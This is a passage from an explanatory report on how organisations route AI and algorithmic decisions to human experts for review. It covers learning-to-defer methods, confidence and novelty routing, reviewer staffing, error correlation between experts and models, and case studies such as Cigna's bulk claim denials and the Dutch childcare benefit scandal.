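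(1 − *s*(*x*)) × *w*<sub>model</sub> + *s*(*x*) × *w*<sub>expert</sub>.

The system should minimize the total of the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it hands over. The best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case. If a review costs money, the expert's probability of being right must exceed the model's by more than *r*/*L*. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the review formula with *c* and *f* varying from case to case.

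Training the model and the deferral rule together can work better than training the model first, estimating how reliable the model and the expert are on each case, and using whichever is better. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the data contain a large group that the expert classifies perfectly and a small group that a simple model could learn. A simple model trained on all the data may learn neither group, because it has to fit both. If it trains together with the deferral rule, it can learn the small group and leave the large one to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag do this by adding "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. Training rewards the model for giving weight to the correct answer and, on cases that the expert got right, to "defer" as well.

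This training needs past cases with both the expert's answer and the correct one. Such records are scarce, so Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data, and many later experiments also simulate the expert. The results therefore show that the method works for experts who behave like the simulated ones.

Recent work has also dropped the assumption that an expert is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. The paper's system learns how an expert's accuracy tends to change over a session and uses feedback on the expert's recent answers. In a test on sorting small photographs into ten categories, with simulated experts whose accuracy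 followed that of three real annotators, the system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than ordinary learning to defer. The gains were similar with the annotators' recorded answers in place of the simulated ones, although one gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Another test used chest X-rays and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a case with the condition scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The average AUROC rose from 0.792 to about 0.837. However, the radiologist was simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the effect of fatigue to make differences between methods visible. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a real hospital would gain.

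Deferring cases to an expert can tire them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models this effect by making the expert's accuracy depend on the work done so far, so sending an easy case now can reduce accuracy on a hard one later.

### Routing by confidence

Most organisations do not have the records to train a system of this kind and need a simpler routing rule. The usual rule is to send experts the cases where the model is least confident. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) supports this rule with results from an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's prediction as well added negligible benefit. Participants also made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, which is another reason not to assign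 them those cases.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, has proposed a similar division of work in radiology. According to Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the AI would read the cases it is confident about and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they were unsure. The proposal is based on a study of 227 radiologists. The AI had a higher AUROC than 78 percent of them, but seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average.

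The main weakness of this rule is that experts never see the model's confident errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images of the digestive tract whose resolution differed from that of its training images. The model's accuracy was 68 percent overall and 85 percent on the quarter of images it was most confident about, but it detected only 61 percent of the abnormal cases in that quarter. A clinic that automated those readings would have cleared the other 39 percent without expert review. When the researchers instead divided the images at random between training and testing, the most confident quarter contained no errors, so a clinic that tested the rule only on images like those used in training would not have discovered the problem.

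A language model's confidence can also be a poor guide to whether its answers are right. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), two small models answered each medical exam question 20 times, and the agreement between the answers was used as a measure of confidence. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79 percent of the time and the smaller one 68 percent. Agreement was a much better guide on mathematics problems. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) paired 23 expert players with AI agents in a question-answering game. When the players and the AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was nearly useless as a guide.

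The routing rule misses confident errors because it uses the model's own estimate of *e*, and whatever made the prediction wrong has often made that estimate wrong too. The lender's software misses most of the pay of agency workers like the nurse, so they can look in the data like people with very low incomes, and the model refuses them with high confidence. If 300 of the 9,000 unreviewed decisions concern such workers and 60 of those 300 are wrong, reviewing all 300 would gain $65,400, but a rule based on confidence will never select them.

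### Consequence, unfamiliarity and chance

Routing by consequence sends experts the decisions where a mistake would cost most. It does not rely on the model's confidence, so it can catch confident errors in large loans. On its own, though, it will also select large loans that the model almost certainly has right, and the $200,000 example shows how review can make those worse. It is better to rank cases by the whole value of a review,

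*L* × (*e* × (*c* + *f*) − *f*) − *r*.

By this measure, reviewing a decision with $20,000 at stake and a 10 percent chance of error is worth $1,010, while reviewing one with $2,000 at stake and a 25 percent chance of error is worth $290. Ranking by confidence alone would put the second decision first because it is more likely to be wrong.

Experts can also review the cases that look least like the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues call this novelty rejection and distinguish it from ambiguity rejection, where the case is familiar but the available facts do not determine the answer. A model can be very confident about an unfamiliar case because it extends a pattern beyond the data that supported it. A novelty check can therefore catch errors that a confidence rule misses, including those caused by broken sensors, deliberately misleading inputs or drift (a change over time in the incoming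 cases or in how they relate to outcomes). The check can also run before the model, so it is easy to add to an existing system.

Novelty checks send unusual cases to an expert, but these cases are often easy. An applicant with an income far above any in the training data may be an obvious approval. Novelty checks also miss errors on cases that look ordinary. If the software drops all but one of an agency worker's employers before the model receives the data, the application looks like a common one from someone with a low income, so checks for uncertainty or novelty would not flag it.

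Random selection can find such a case because it uses no information about the case. It is an expensive way to correct errors. In the example, the lender lost $12,400 by reviewing 1,000 random decisions, but it also learned roughly how often the model is wrong on decisions that nobody would otherwise review. A sample of 200 would cost about $2,500 a month, which is cheap if it leads someone to notice the agency workers.

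Without some random review, a system that learns from its reviewers' answers can stop collecting the evidence it needs to correct its mistakes. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues studied, the system learned whether an answer was right only if it sent the question to an expert. After a few lucky answers, a version that relied on its running averages could overestimate the model's accuracy at that level of confidence and stop sending those questions. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming that the model is less accurate than the results so far suggest, and relaxing the assumption as evidence accumulates. Mou and colleagues describe a similar problem with tired experts, where a system that has almost stopped deferring to someone cannot detect that the person has recovered.

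A sensible routing rule for the lender would combine these methods. Underwriters would spend most of their time on the cases with the highest review value, and the rest on unfamiliar applications, a small random sample and any group that the sample had shown to be at risk.

### When experts are scarce

So far, we have assumed that the underwriters can review every case worth reviewing. Suppose they can read only 600 of the 1,500 decisions a month that pass the break-even point. The lender should have them review the 600 with the highest review value. If the lowest-value case among them has an error probability of 15 percent, reviewing it gains $146 after paying for the underwriter's time. The first case left out is worth nearly as much, so the lender is losing money by employing too few underwriters.

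When cases arrive unevenly and wait in a queue, sending one more to a busy underwriter delays every case that arrives after it, which a monthly limit does not account for. Saketos and colleagues therefore add a penalty for waiting to the penalty for review. The best policy sends a question to the expert only if the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the combined penalties for the review and the delay it causes, so the system should send fewer questions as the backlog grows. In their main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The expert had a 35 percent chance of completing a question in any round. Under these settings, the best policy never sends the expert an answer that is more than 69 percent likely to be right, even when the queue is empty, and it sends nothing once eight questions are waiting.

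These figures come from a model in which the expert is always right. A real expert with a long queue might hurry and make more mistakes, which would be another reason to send fewer cases.

Under this policy, a lender could treat two applicants with identical files differently because one applied in a busy week. The lender can limit this by reserving some review capacity for the decisions that would do the most harm if wrong, or by delaying those decisions until an underwriter is free. A lender with several underwriters can also match cases to their strengths. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies how a system can learn each agent's abilities while keeping within that agent's long-run workload limit.

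### Withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong

In some settings, such as emergency medicine, an expert decides every case anyway, and the choice is whether to show the model's prediction. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated a system in which a second model, the auditor, looks for predictions that are likely to be wrong and hides them from the clinician. The aim is to prevent automation bias by removing bad advice before the clinician can follow it.

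The researchers used records from emergency departments in Nashville and Boston. In the triage task, the model predicted whether a patient would die during the visit or need intensive care within 24 hours, using 60,361 records from Nashville and 393,576 from Boston. In the discharge task, it predicted whether the patient would return within 30 days, using about 59,000 records from Nashville and about 363,000 from Boston. The researchers trained the models on three quarters of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and repeated the procedure 30 times. They compared three auditors, two that predicted whether the model was wrong and one that predicted whether it was uncertain.

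The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, but their responses to the predictions were simulated. A simulated clinician always accepted a warning about a patient who was elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. For other patients, the clinician accepted 20 percent of warnings. Clinicians changed their minds only when the model predicted a worse outcome than they had expected.

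The table gives the average AUROC for each arrangement, using the best of the three auditors in each row:

| Task | Model alone | Clinician alone | Every prediction shown | Some predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

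Withholding some predictions worked better than showing them all at discharge, where the clinicians were better than the model. But it beat every alternative only for discharge in Nashville. In Boston, the clinicians did better at discharge without the model than with any version of it. At triage, where the model was better than the clinicians, hiding some of its predictions removed useful advice. Brown and colleagues also tested an artificial model that was right 95 percent of the time. Showing all its predictions beat withholding some of them in all four cases, although at triage the model alone did slightly better still.

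The researchers also compared error rates between patient groups defined by race, age and gender. When the model was better than the clinicians, withholding some of its predictions left the differences between groups no larger than they were for clinicians alone. When the clinicians were better, their unaided decisions were at least as fair as those made with some predictions withheld.

The simulated behaviour limits what a hospital can conclude from these results. The simulated clinicians never accepted a reassuring prediction, so the simulation could measure the harm from false alarms but not from sick patients wrongly predicted to be safe. The records are also an imperfect standard, because prompt treatment may have prevented a bad outcome that a triage nurse correctly feared. The simulated clinicians also did not react to a missing prediction, but real ones might learn that the system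 hides its doubtful predictions and trust the visible ones too much. This would increase automation bias if the auditor became less accurate over time. Brown and colleagues suggest a clinical trial comparing clinicians who see every prediction, only some of them, or none.

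## Choosing the experts and giving them time and authority

In the lender example, the underwriters were assumed to catch 70 percent of the errors they saw. In a real organisation, the catch rate depends on who the reviewers are, how long they have for each case, what they can look up, and what happens to them when they disagree with the software.

### What experts do at each stage

Experts should start work before anyone trains the model, because someone has to define the correct answer. Michigan's caseworkers, for example, could have asked for a separate category for claimants who had received too much money by mistake. The Dutch tax authority had a similar problem with a model that scored applications for childcare and rent benefits. It built the model to find applications likely to contain errors, but a parliamentary inquiry found that in practice the authority confused the risk of error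 with the risk of fraud. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a Dutch government study of how staff handled the selected applications, quotes this finding.

In medicine, a laboratory test can sometimes establish the correct answer. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* (Bencardino, Lodola and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for early cancer in the gullet. More than ten expert endoscopists annotated its training images, and tissue samples confirmed the diagnoses. Tissue samples are less reliable for the mildest precancerous changes, and some developers left those cases out of their studies. An expert should point out this gap before launch, because doctors will see these patients in practice.

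Experts should also help choose the measure of success. The harm caused by errors that remain after review is a better measure than the number of cases cleared per hour, which is easy to count but rewards reviewers for agreeing with the software.

The experts then write the review criteria, which set out what evidence reviewers should examine, what justifies an override and what to do when evidence is missing. For the lender, the criteria might require underwriters to compare the recorded income with three months of bank statements, and to phone the applicant before refusing a loan over a missing statement.

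Once the system is running, experts judge cases, settle disagreements and advise on changes to the model. An underwriter who sees the wrong income for a third agency nurse should be able to report the pattern to the engineers and get an answer. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on working relationships with developers, colleagues and the people affected by decisions. Banks also warns that confident-sounding software may discourage professionals from asking each other for advice. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't test these claims, but the Dutch finance ministry similarly concluded from its own model that data specialists and reviewers need an adequate feedback loop.

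### Testing experts without the model

A job title is weak evidence that someone can do a particular review. An underwriter who has spent ten years on mortgages may know little about agency pay. Bencardino and colleagues report that general endoscopists found 67 percent of early cancers and precancerous growths in video recordings without software and 79 percent with it. It is harder to judge whether a tumour has grown into a deeper layer of the gullet. By one estimate, experts judging from images recognised only 43.8 percent of the tumours that had done so.

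An organisation should test candidates on past cases before it relies on them. The candidates should have the same files and time as they would in the job, but not the model's predictions. The correct answers should come from something other than the candidates' opinions, such as a tissue sample or an employer's weekly wage records. The test should count false positives and false negatives separately, because if 5 percent of claims are fraudulent, someone who marks every claim as honest will be right about 95 percent of them.

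The number of cases also affects how precisely a candidate's error rate can be measured. A candidate who gets 20 of 200 cases wrong has a measured error rate of 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 7 to 15 percent. Two hundred cases are therefore enough to reject someone who is clearly unsuitable, but not to rank two good candidates.

### When experts disagree about the answer

A high rate of agreement between experts can be misleading when the condition is rare. Suppose two caseworkers each label 5 percent of claims as fraudulent. If they picked those claims at random, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, of all claims. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

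kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Caseworkers can agree on 92 percent of claims and still have a kappa of only 0.16, which means they have very different ideas of which claims are fraudulent.

Experts should judge disputed cases separately and write down their reasons before discussing the cases, so that the most senior person's opinion does not decide the outcome. The reasons often show how to resolve the disagreement. If one of two underwriters overlooked a bank statement, the answer is clear once both have read it. If they interpret "stable income" differently, the team should rewrite the criterion and judge the affected cases again.

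Sometimes two experts know the same facts, apply the same criteria and still disagree. A test of the experts should not count this as an error by either of them. Training the model on a majority vote would hide the disagreement and make the model look more certain than the experts are. The organisation should record the disagreement and choose a default, such as giving an applicant the benefit of the doubt.

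Developers may also be able to ask a question that experts can agree on. Bencardino and colleagues describe software meant to outline abnormal tissue in the gullet, a task on which even experts differ considerably. Its outlines were poor, but it consistently found the most suspicious area, which a doctor needs to know when taking a tissue sample.

### Why the expert's errors must differ from the model's

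A reviewer who is right about 90 percent of cases will not necessarily catch 90 percent of a model's mistakes, because the cases the model gets wrong may be the ones the reviewer also gets wrong. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure this overlap with the error correlation, ρ. It is 0 when the two make errors independently and rises as they make more of them on the same cases. If *e*<sub>H</sub> is the expert's error rate and *e*<sub>M</sub> is the model's, then

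P(both wrong) = *e*<sub>H</sub> × *e*<sub>M</sub> + ρ × √(*e*<sub>H</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>H</sub>) × *e*<sub>M</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>M</sub>)).

Suppose the expert is wrong 10 percent of the time and the model 4 percent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.4 percent of cases, so the expert catches 90 percent of the model's errors. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong in 0.004 + 0.5 × 0.0588 = 0.0334, or 3.34 percent, of cases, and the expert catches only 17 percent of the model's errors.

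The table shows what happens in 1,000 yes-or-no cases, 40 of which the model gets wrong:

| ρ | Model's errors the expert catches | Model's errors the expert shares | Correct predictions the expert disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 4 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 22 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 33 | 67 |

The expert is equally accurate in every row, so a test of accuracy alone would not distinguish a very useful reviewer from a nearly useless one. The test should include cases that the model got wrong. A random 1,000 cases would contain only about 40 model errors, so collecting 100 known errors and mixing them with correct predictions is more efficient.

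The last column is a reason for caution even when errors are independent. If the expert's answer always replaced the model's, errors would rise from 40 to 100, so a disagreement should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic override. Suppose a second expert, who is also wrong 10 percent of the time and independently of the other two, settles the 132 disputed cases in the first row. On average, this corrects 32.4 errors and introduces 9.6, which leaves about 17.

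The expert's and the model's errors become correlated when both rely on the same information. An underwriter who sees only the nurse's recorded income will probably make the model's mistake, however skilled they are, but might avoid it by reading her bank statements. Correlation also rises if the model learned from the same expert's past decisions, or if the expert sees the prediction before forming an opinion. An organisation can reduce this correlation by choosing reviewers who did not label the training data and giving them evidence the model never received.

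### Bulk denials at Cigna

The US health insurer Cigna had doctors sign its denials but gave them little to review. Its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") process checks each billed test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. When they do not match, a Cigna doctor, called a medical director, signs the denial. Like Michigan's system, PxDx applies rules that people wrote, and Cigna (2025) denies that it is an "algorithm".

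ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors did not open patient files, and one former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in 10 seconds. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases.

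Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment and that nobody loses care, because the review happens after treatment. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim.

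Even without the disputed average, the number of claims left doctors little time to review each one. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. If that doctor had spent 240 hours only on those claims, each would have received about seven seconds. The information Cigna lists is also largely what the software had already compared, so a doctor who read it carefully would usually reach the same answer as the software.

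Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Few patients go that far, and Cigna expected only 5 percent to appeal. The reporting does not show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. The executive who developed PxDx said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

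Patients sued in July 2023, arguing that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected Cigna's reading of that promise, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage the judge had to accept the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits and found that three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx. According to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they were still taking testimony in August 2026, and the trial was set for November 2027.

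### Calculating how many reviewers are needed

An organisation can check before launch whether its experts will have enough time:

reviewers needed = (cases per month × minutes per case) / (60 × review hours per reviewer per month).

The minutes per case should come from timing experts on real files. The average is the right figure even if most files are quick, because a few very long ones can take up much of the month. Review hours are a reviewer's paid hours minus leave, meetings, training and breaks, perhaps 120 hours out of 160.

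The lender had 1,500 decisions a month worth reviewing. At 30 minutes each, the reviews would take 750 hours, the work of 6.25 underwriters. If one case in ten needs a second opinion, the total rises to 825 hours and 6.9 underwriters. Seven would have almost no spare time in a busy week, so the lender should employ eight or decide in advance which reviews to drop. With only two and a half underwriters, it could review 600 cases properly or give all 1,500 just 12 minutes each.

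Reviewing Cigna's 150,000 denials a month at five minutes each would take 12,500 hours, the work of about 104 doctors. At 1.2 seconds each, the reviews take 50 hours, less than half of one doctor's month.

The executive who developed PxDx objected that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. Whether manual review would have been worth the money depends on how thorough it was. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, and at that cost paying for the test would have been cheaper than denying it. But if a five-minute check cost $15 of a doctor's time, Cigna could have checked every denial and kept most of the saving. An insurer that cannot afford even a short check can pay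 the claim instead.

### The Dutch benefit reviewers

The Dutch reviewers had more time than Cigna's doctors, and they made the decisions themselves. From April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored applications each month and selected those with the highest risk of error for manual review. The authority matched the number of selected cases to the staff available, according to the Dutch finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). However, the reviewers did not know an applicant's risk score or why the application had been selected.

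It can be reasonable to hide the score so that it doesn't sway reviewers, but they still need to know what to check. If the model selected a family because the nursery was far from home, a reviewer who knew this could have confirmed the address with one phone call. Reviewers who did not know the model's reasons also could not object to bad ones. For several years the model raised the risk score of applicants without Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory.

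Reviewers instead checked each application against the legal requirements and asked for documents if they found something wrong. If an applicant did not send the documents, or the authority failed to record them properly, the authority could wrongly cut the benefit. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. The authority also used the reviewed applications as examples to develop the model further, so if it wrongly cut a benefit over a lost document, the model could have learned that a correct application was incorrect.

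The reviewers also had little power over the consequences. The ministry admits that the authority applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could lead to a large repayment. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the example of a missing signature on a childcare contract. Amnesty also reports that the authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it an incentive to find against even applicants who had done nothing wrong.

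The model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of cases. The 2024 study did not assess whether those decisions were right, so this rate does not measure the model's accuracy. The study tested whether reviewers treated these applicants more harshly than people selected in other ways, and found no sign that they did. In its childcare sample, staff sent reminders to 71 of the 221 applicants selected by the model who had not fully answered a request for documents, compared with 14 of 197 in the comparison group. The evidence for rent benefit is weaker because the comparison group was unsuitable. Still, the results suggest that replacing the model would not have been enough, because the review itself often gave people little chance to correct a mistake.

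### Access to information and freedom to override

Reviewers need the original documents as well as the software's summary of them, a way to contact the person concerned, and the reasons for the selection. They also need to be able to choose a proportionate outcome. If the only options are to approve an application or stop the whole benefit, a caseworker who finds an honest mistake of €50 has no good decision available. *Designing the screen and deciding when to reveal the prediction are separate problems.*

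An override should take no more effort than an acceptance. The consultants' plan in Michigan, which required a manager's approval only for disagreement, would have made it easier to agree. Productivity targets can have the same effect. If accepting a prediction takes two minutes and overriding it takes 40, an underwriter with a daily quota could accept 20 predictions in the time it takes to override one. The lender could give credit for the time a case reasonably needs, and keep override counts out of pay and promotion decisions.

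Some overrides will be wrong, so managers should check them. But they should also check accepted predictions, and judge each decision by whether it was right rather than whether it matched the model. When a reviewer's careful override turns out to be wrong, managers should explain the error rather than penalize the reviewer, because the whole team would learn from a penalty to agree with the model.

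### Skill loss and unaided practice

Even well-chosen reviewers may become less accurate if software does most of their work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. As a system does more, its operators get less practice, so they are less prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI has the same effect on the people who oversee it. It recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from people writing or programming with AI, not from experts reviewing cases.

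A study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, is closer to expert review. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. It compares examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

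The cause is less certain, because the study was observational and something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if their skills had not changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built over thousands of examinations. The study is a good reason to watch for skill loss, but it does not show how much of the fall the software caused.

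If experts' skills do decline, the catch rate could fall for two reasons. Experts would make more errors of their own, and those who rely more on the software would also share more of its errors.

Regular unaided practice is a precaution that adds little work. The lender could hide the model's prediction on 5 percent of the files its underwriters already review, or 75 files a month. It could then keep measuring each underwriter's accuracy and how much their errors overlap with the model's. New underwriters should review more files this way, because they may otherwise never learn to assess an application themselves.

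The main objection to unaided work is that it can harm people if the software helps. A hospital may not want to switch off a tool that finds cancers. Its doctors could instead practise on recordings of past patients whose diagnoses are known, or write down their own judgement of a scan before they see the software's.

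## Designing the review so that experts notice errors

Even experts with enough skill, time and authority accept some wrong predictions and reject some correct ones. How often they do so depends partly on what they see, when they see it and what they have to do before they can agree.

### How people and AI perform together

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, which combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

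The experiments measured performance on different scales, so the researchers converted every result to a common measure called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>1</sub> − *M*<sub>2</sub>) / *S*.

*M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> are the average scores of the two groups, *S* is the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary), and *J* is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. Suppose underwriters working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If they average 75.3 points with AI, *g* is about 0.53, the meta-analysis's average gain over people working alone. When people with AI were compared with either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, the average *g* was −0.35, equivalent to losing 3.5 points on the same test. This second average uses only 171 results because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

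The same researchers published a meta-analysis of 370 results in 2024, mostly from traditional AI, and found a similar pattern. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The 2024 figures are more relevant to loan scoring and fraud detection, because the 2026 analysis excluded simple predictive models and classifiers.

People gained more from AI when the AI alone outperformed them, so a gain over unaided people may mean only that they sometimes followed a better system. Results were also better on both comparisons when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. This is consistent with using a rule to route each case to whichever handles it better, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

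The averages are a poor guide to any particular review, because about 93 percent of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better of the two is demanding, since an organisation may not know beforehand whether its experts or its model will do better.

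### Doctors using a failing system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when an AI system gets worse during use. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training and 11 were experienced doctors. Half saw the AI's recommendation before hearing each recording. The other half gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the recommendation.

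The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests. They then lowered its accuracy after every ten recordings, from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally 0 percent. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58 percent of the AI's errors and followed the other 42 percent.

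In the first block, by contrast, participants did worse than the AI because they rejected too much good advice. Given their accuracy of 81 percent, their false-override rate, the share of the AI's correct recommendations that they rejected, was between 9.5 percent (if they caught none of its errors) and 21 percent (if they caught all of them).

Few participants realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said that it had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants lost confidence in their own answers faster than they lost trust in the AI. Those who answered first became less confident in their unaided answers, even though those answers were no less accurate. The researchers tentatively suggest that people who had read about the system's 96 percent accuracy doubted themselves instead of the machine.

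The experiment was limited because participants had little information about the patients. The reliability also always fell in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. Few real systems are wrong every time, but a model can be consistently wrong about one group, as the lender's software is about nurses with several employers.

### Experts who discount correct predictions

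Experts also ignore good advice from systems that work well. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) had five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of them from patients with a dangerously narrowed heart valve. The cardiologists read the set twice, with a four-week break, and saw an AI's output for half of the scans each time.

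The AI flagged all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists found 79.4 percent of them without its help and 83.8 percent with it, an increase small enough to be due to chance. So even with the AI's help, they rejected about 16 percent of its correct predictions of severe disease. Most of their mistakes were on "low-gradient" cases, in which the pressure difference across the valve is smaller than doctors expect in severe disease.

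Some scepticism was reasonable because the AI also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases. The researchers developed the software themselves, and it uses guideline criteria similar to those that defined a severe case in the study, so its perfect score may overstate how well it would do elsewhere.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with 227 radiologists on which Rajpurkar based his proposal for dividing the work. The radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared these estimates with the combined opinion of five specialists.

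When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but their estimates became no more accurate on average. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that disease was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

The paper traces this to two mistakes in combining evidence, which are easiest to see with odds. A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The researchers describe a radiologist's final estimate as

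log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the disease is present than when it is absent. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what they already know. The first mistake, automation neglect, is giving the AI's output too little weight relative to one's own reading, so that *b* is smaller than *d*.

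Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20 percent, and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 6. The correct final odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60 percent. If *b* is 0.5 and *d* is 1, the radiologist arrives at only 38 percent. This underweighting wastes information, but on its own it can't make decisions worse than ignoring the AI, because the estimate still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

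The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a shadow on the X-ray has already led the radiologist to a probability of 60 percent, or odds of 1.5. The AI's output is based on the same shadow, so its likelihood ratio would be 4 for someone who knew nothing about the case, but is only 1.2 for someone who has seen the shadow. The correct estimate is 64 percent. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second opinion and gives it full weight arrives at 86 percent. The model that fits the data best includes both mistakes, which explains how radiologists can generally underuse the AI and still be misled by it.

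*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment on how people use AI recommendations. But people may behave differently once a system is part of their daily work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined real diagnoses of pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Radiologists' disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. A hospital cannot tell from the rate of agreement alone whether radiologists have learned when to rely on the AI or have stopped checking it.

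### Telling experts that they are checking an AI

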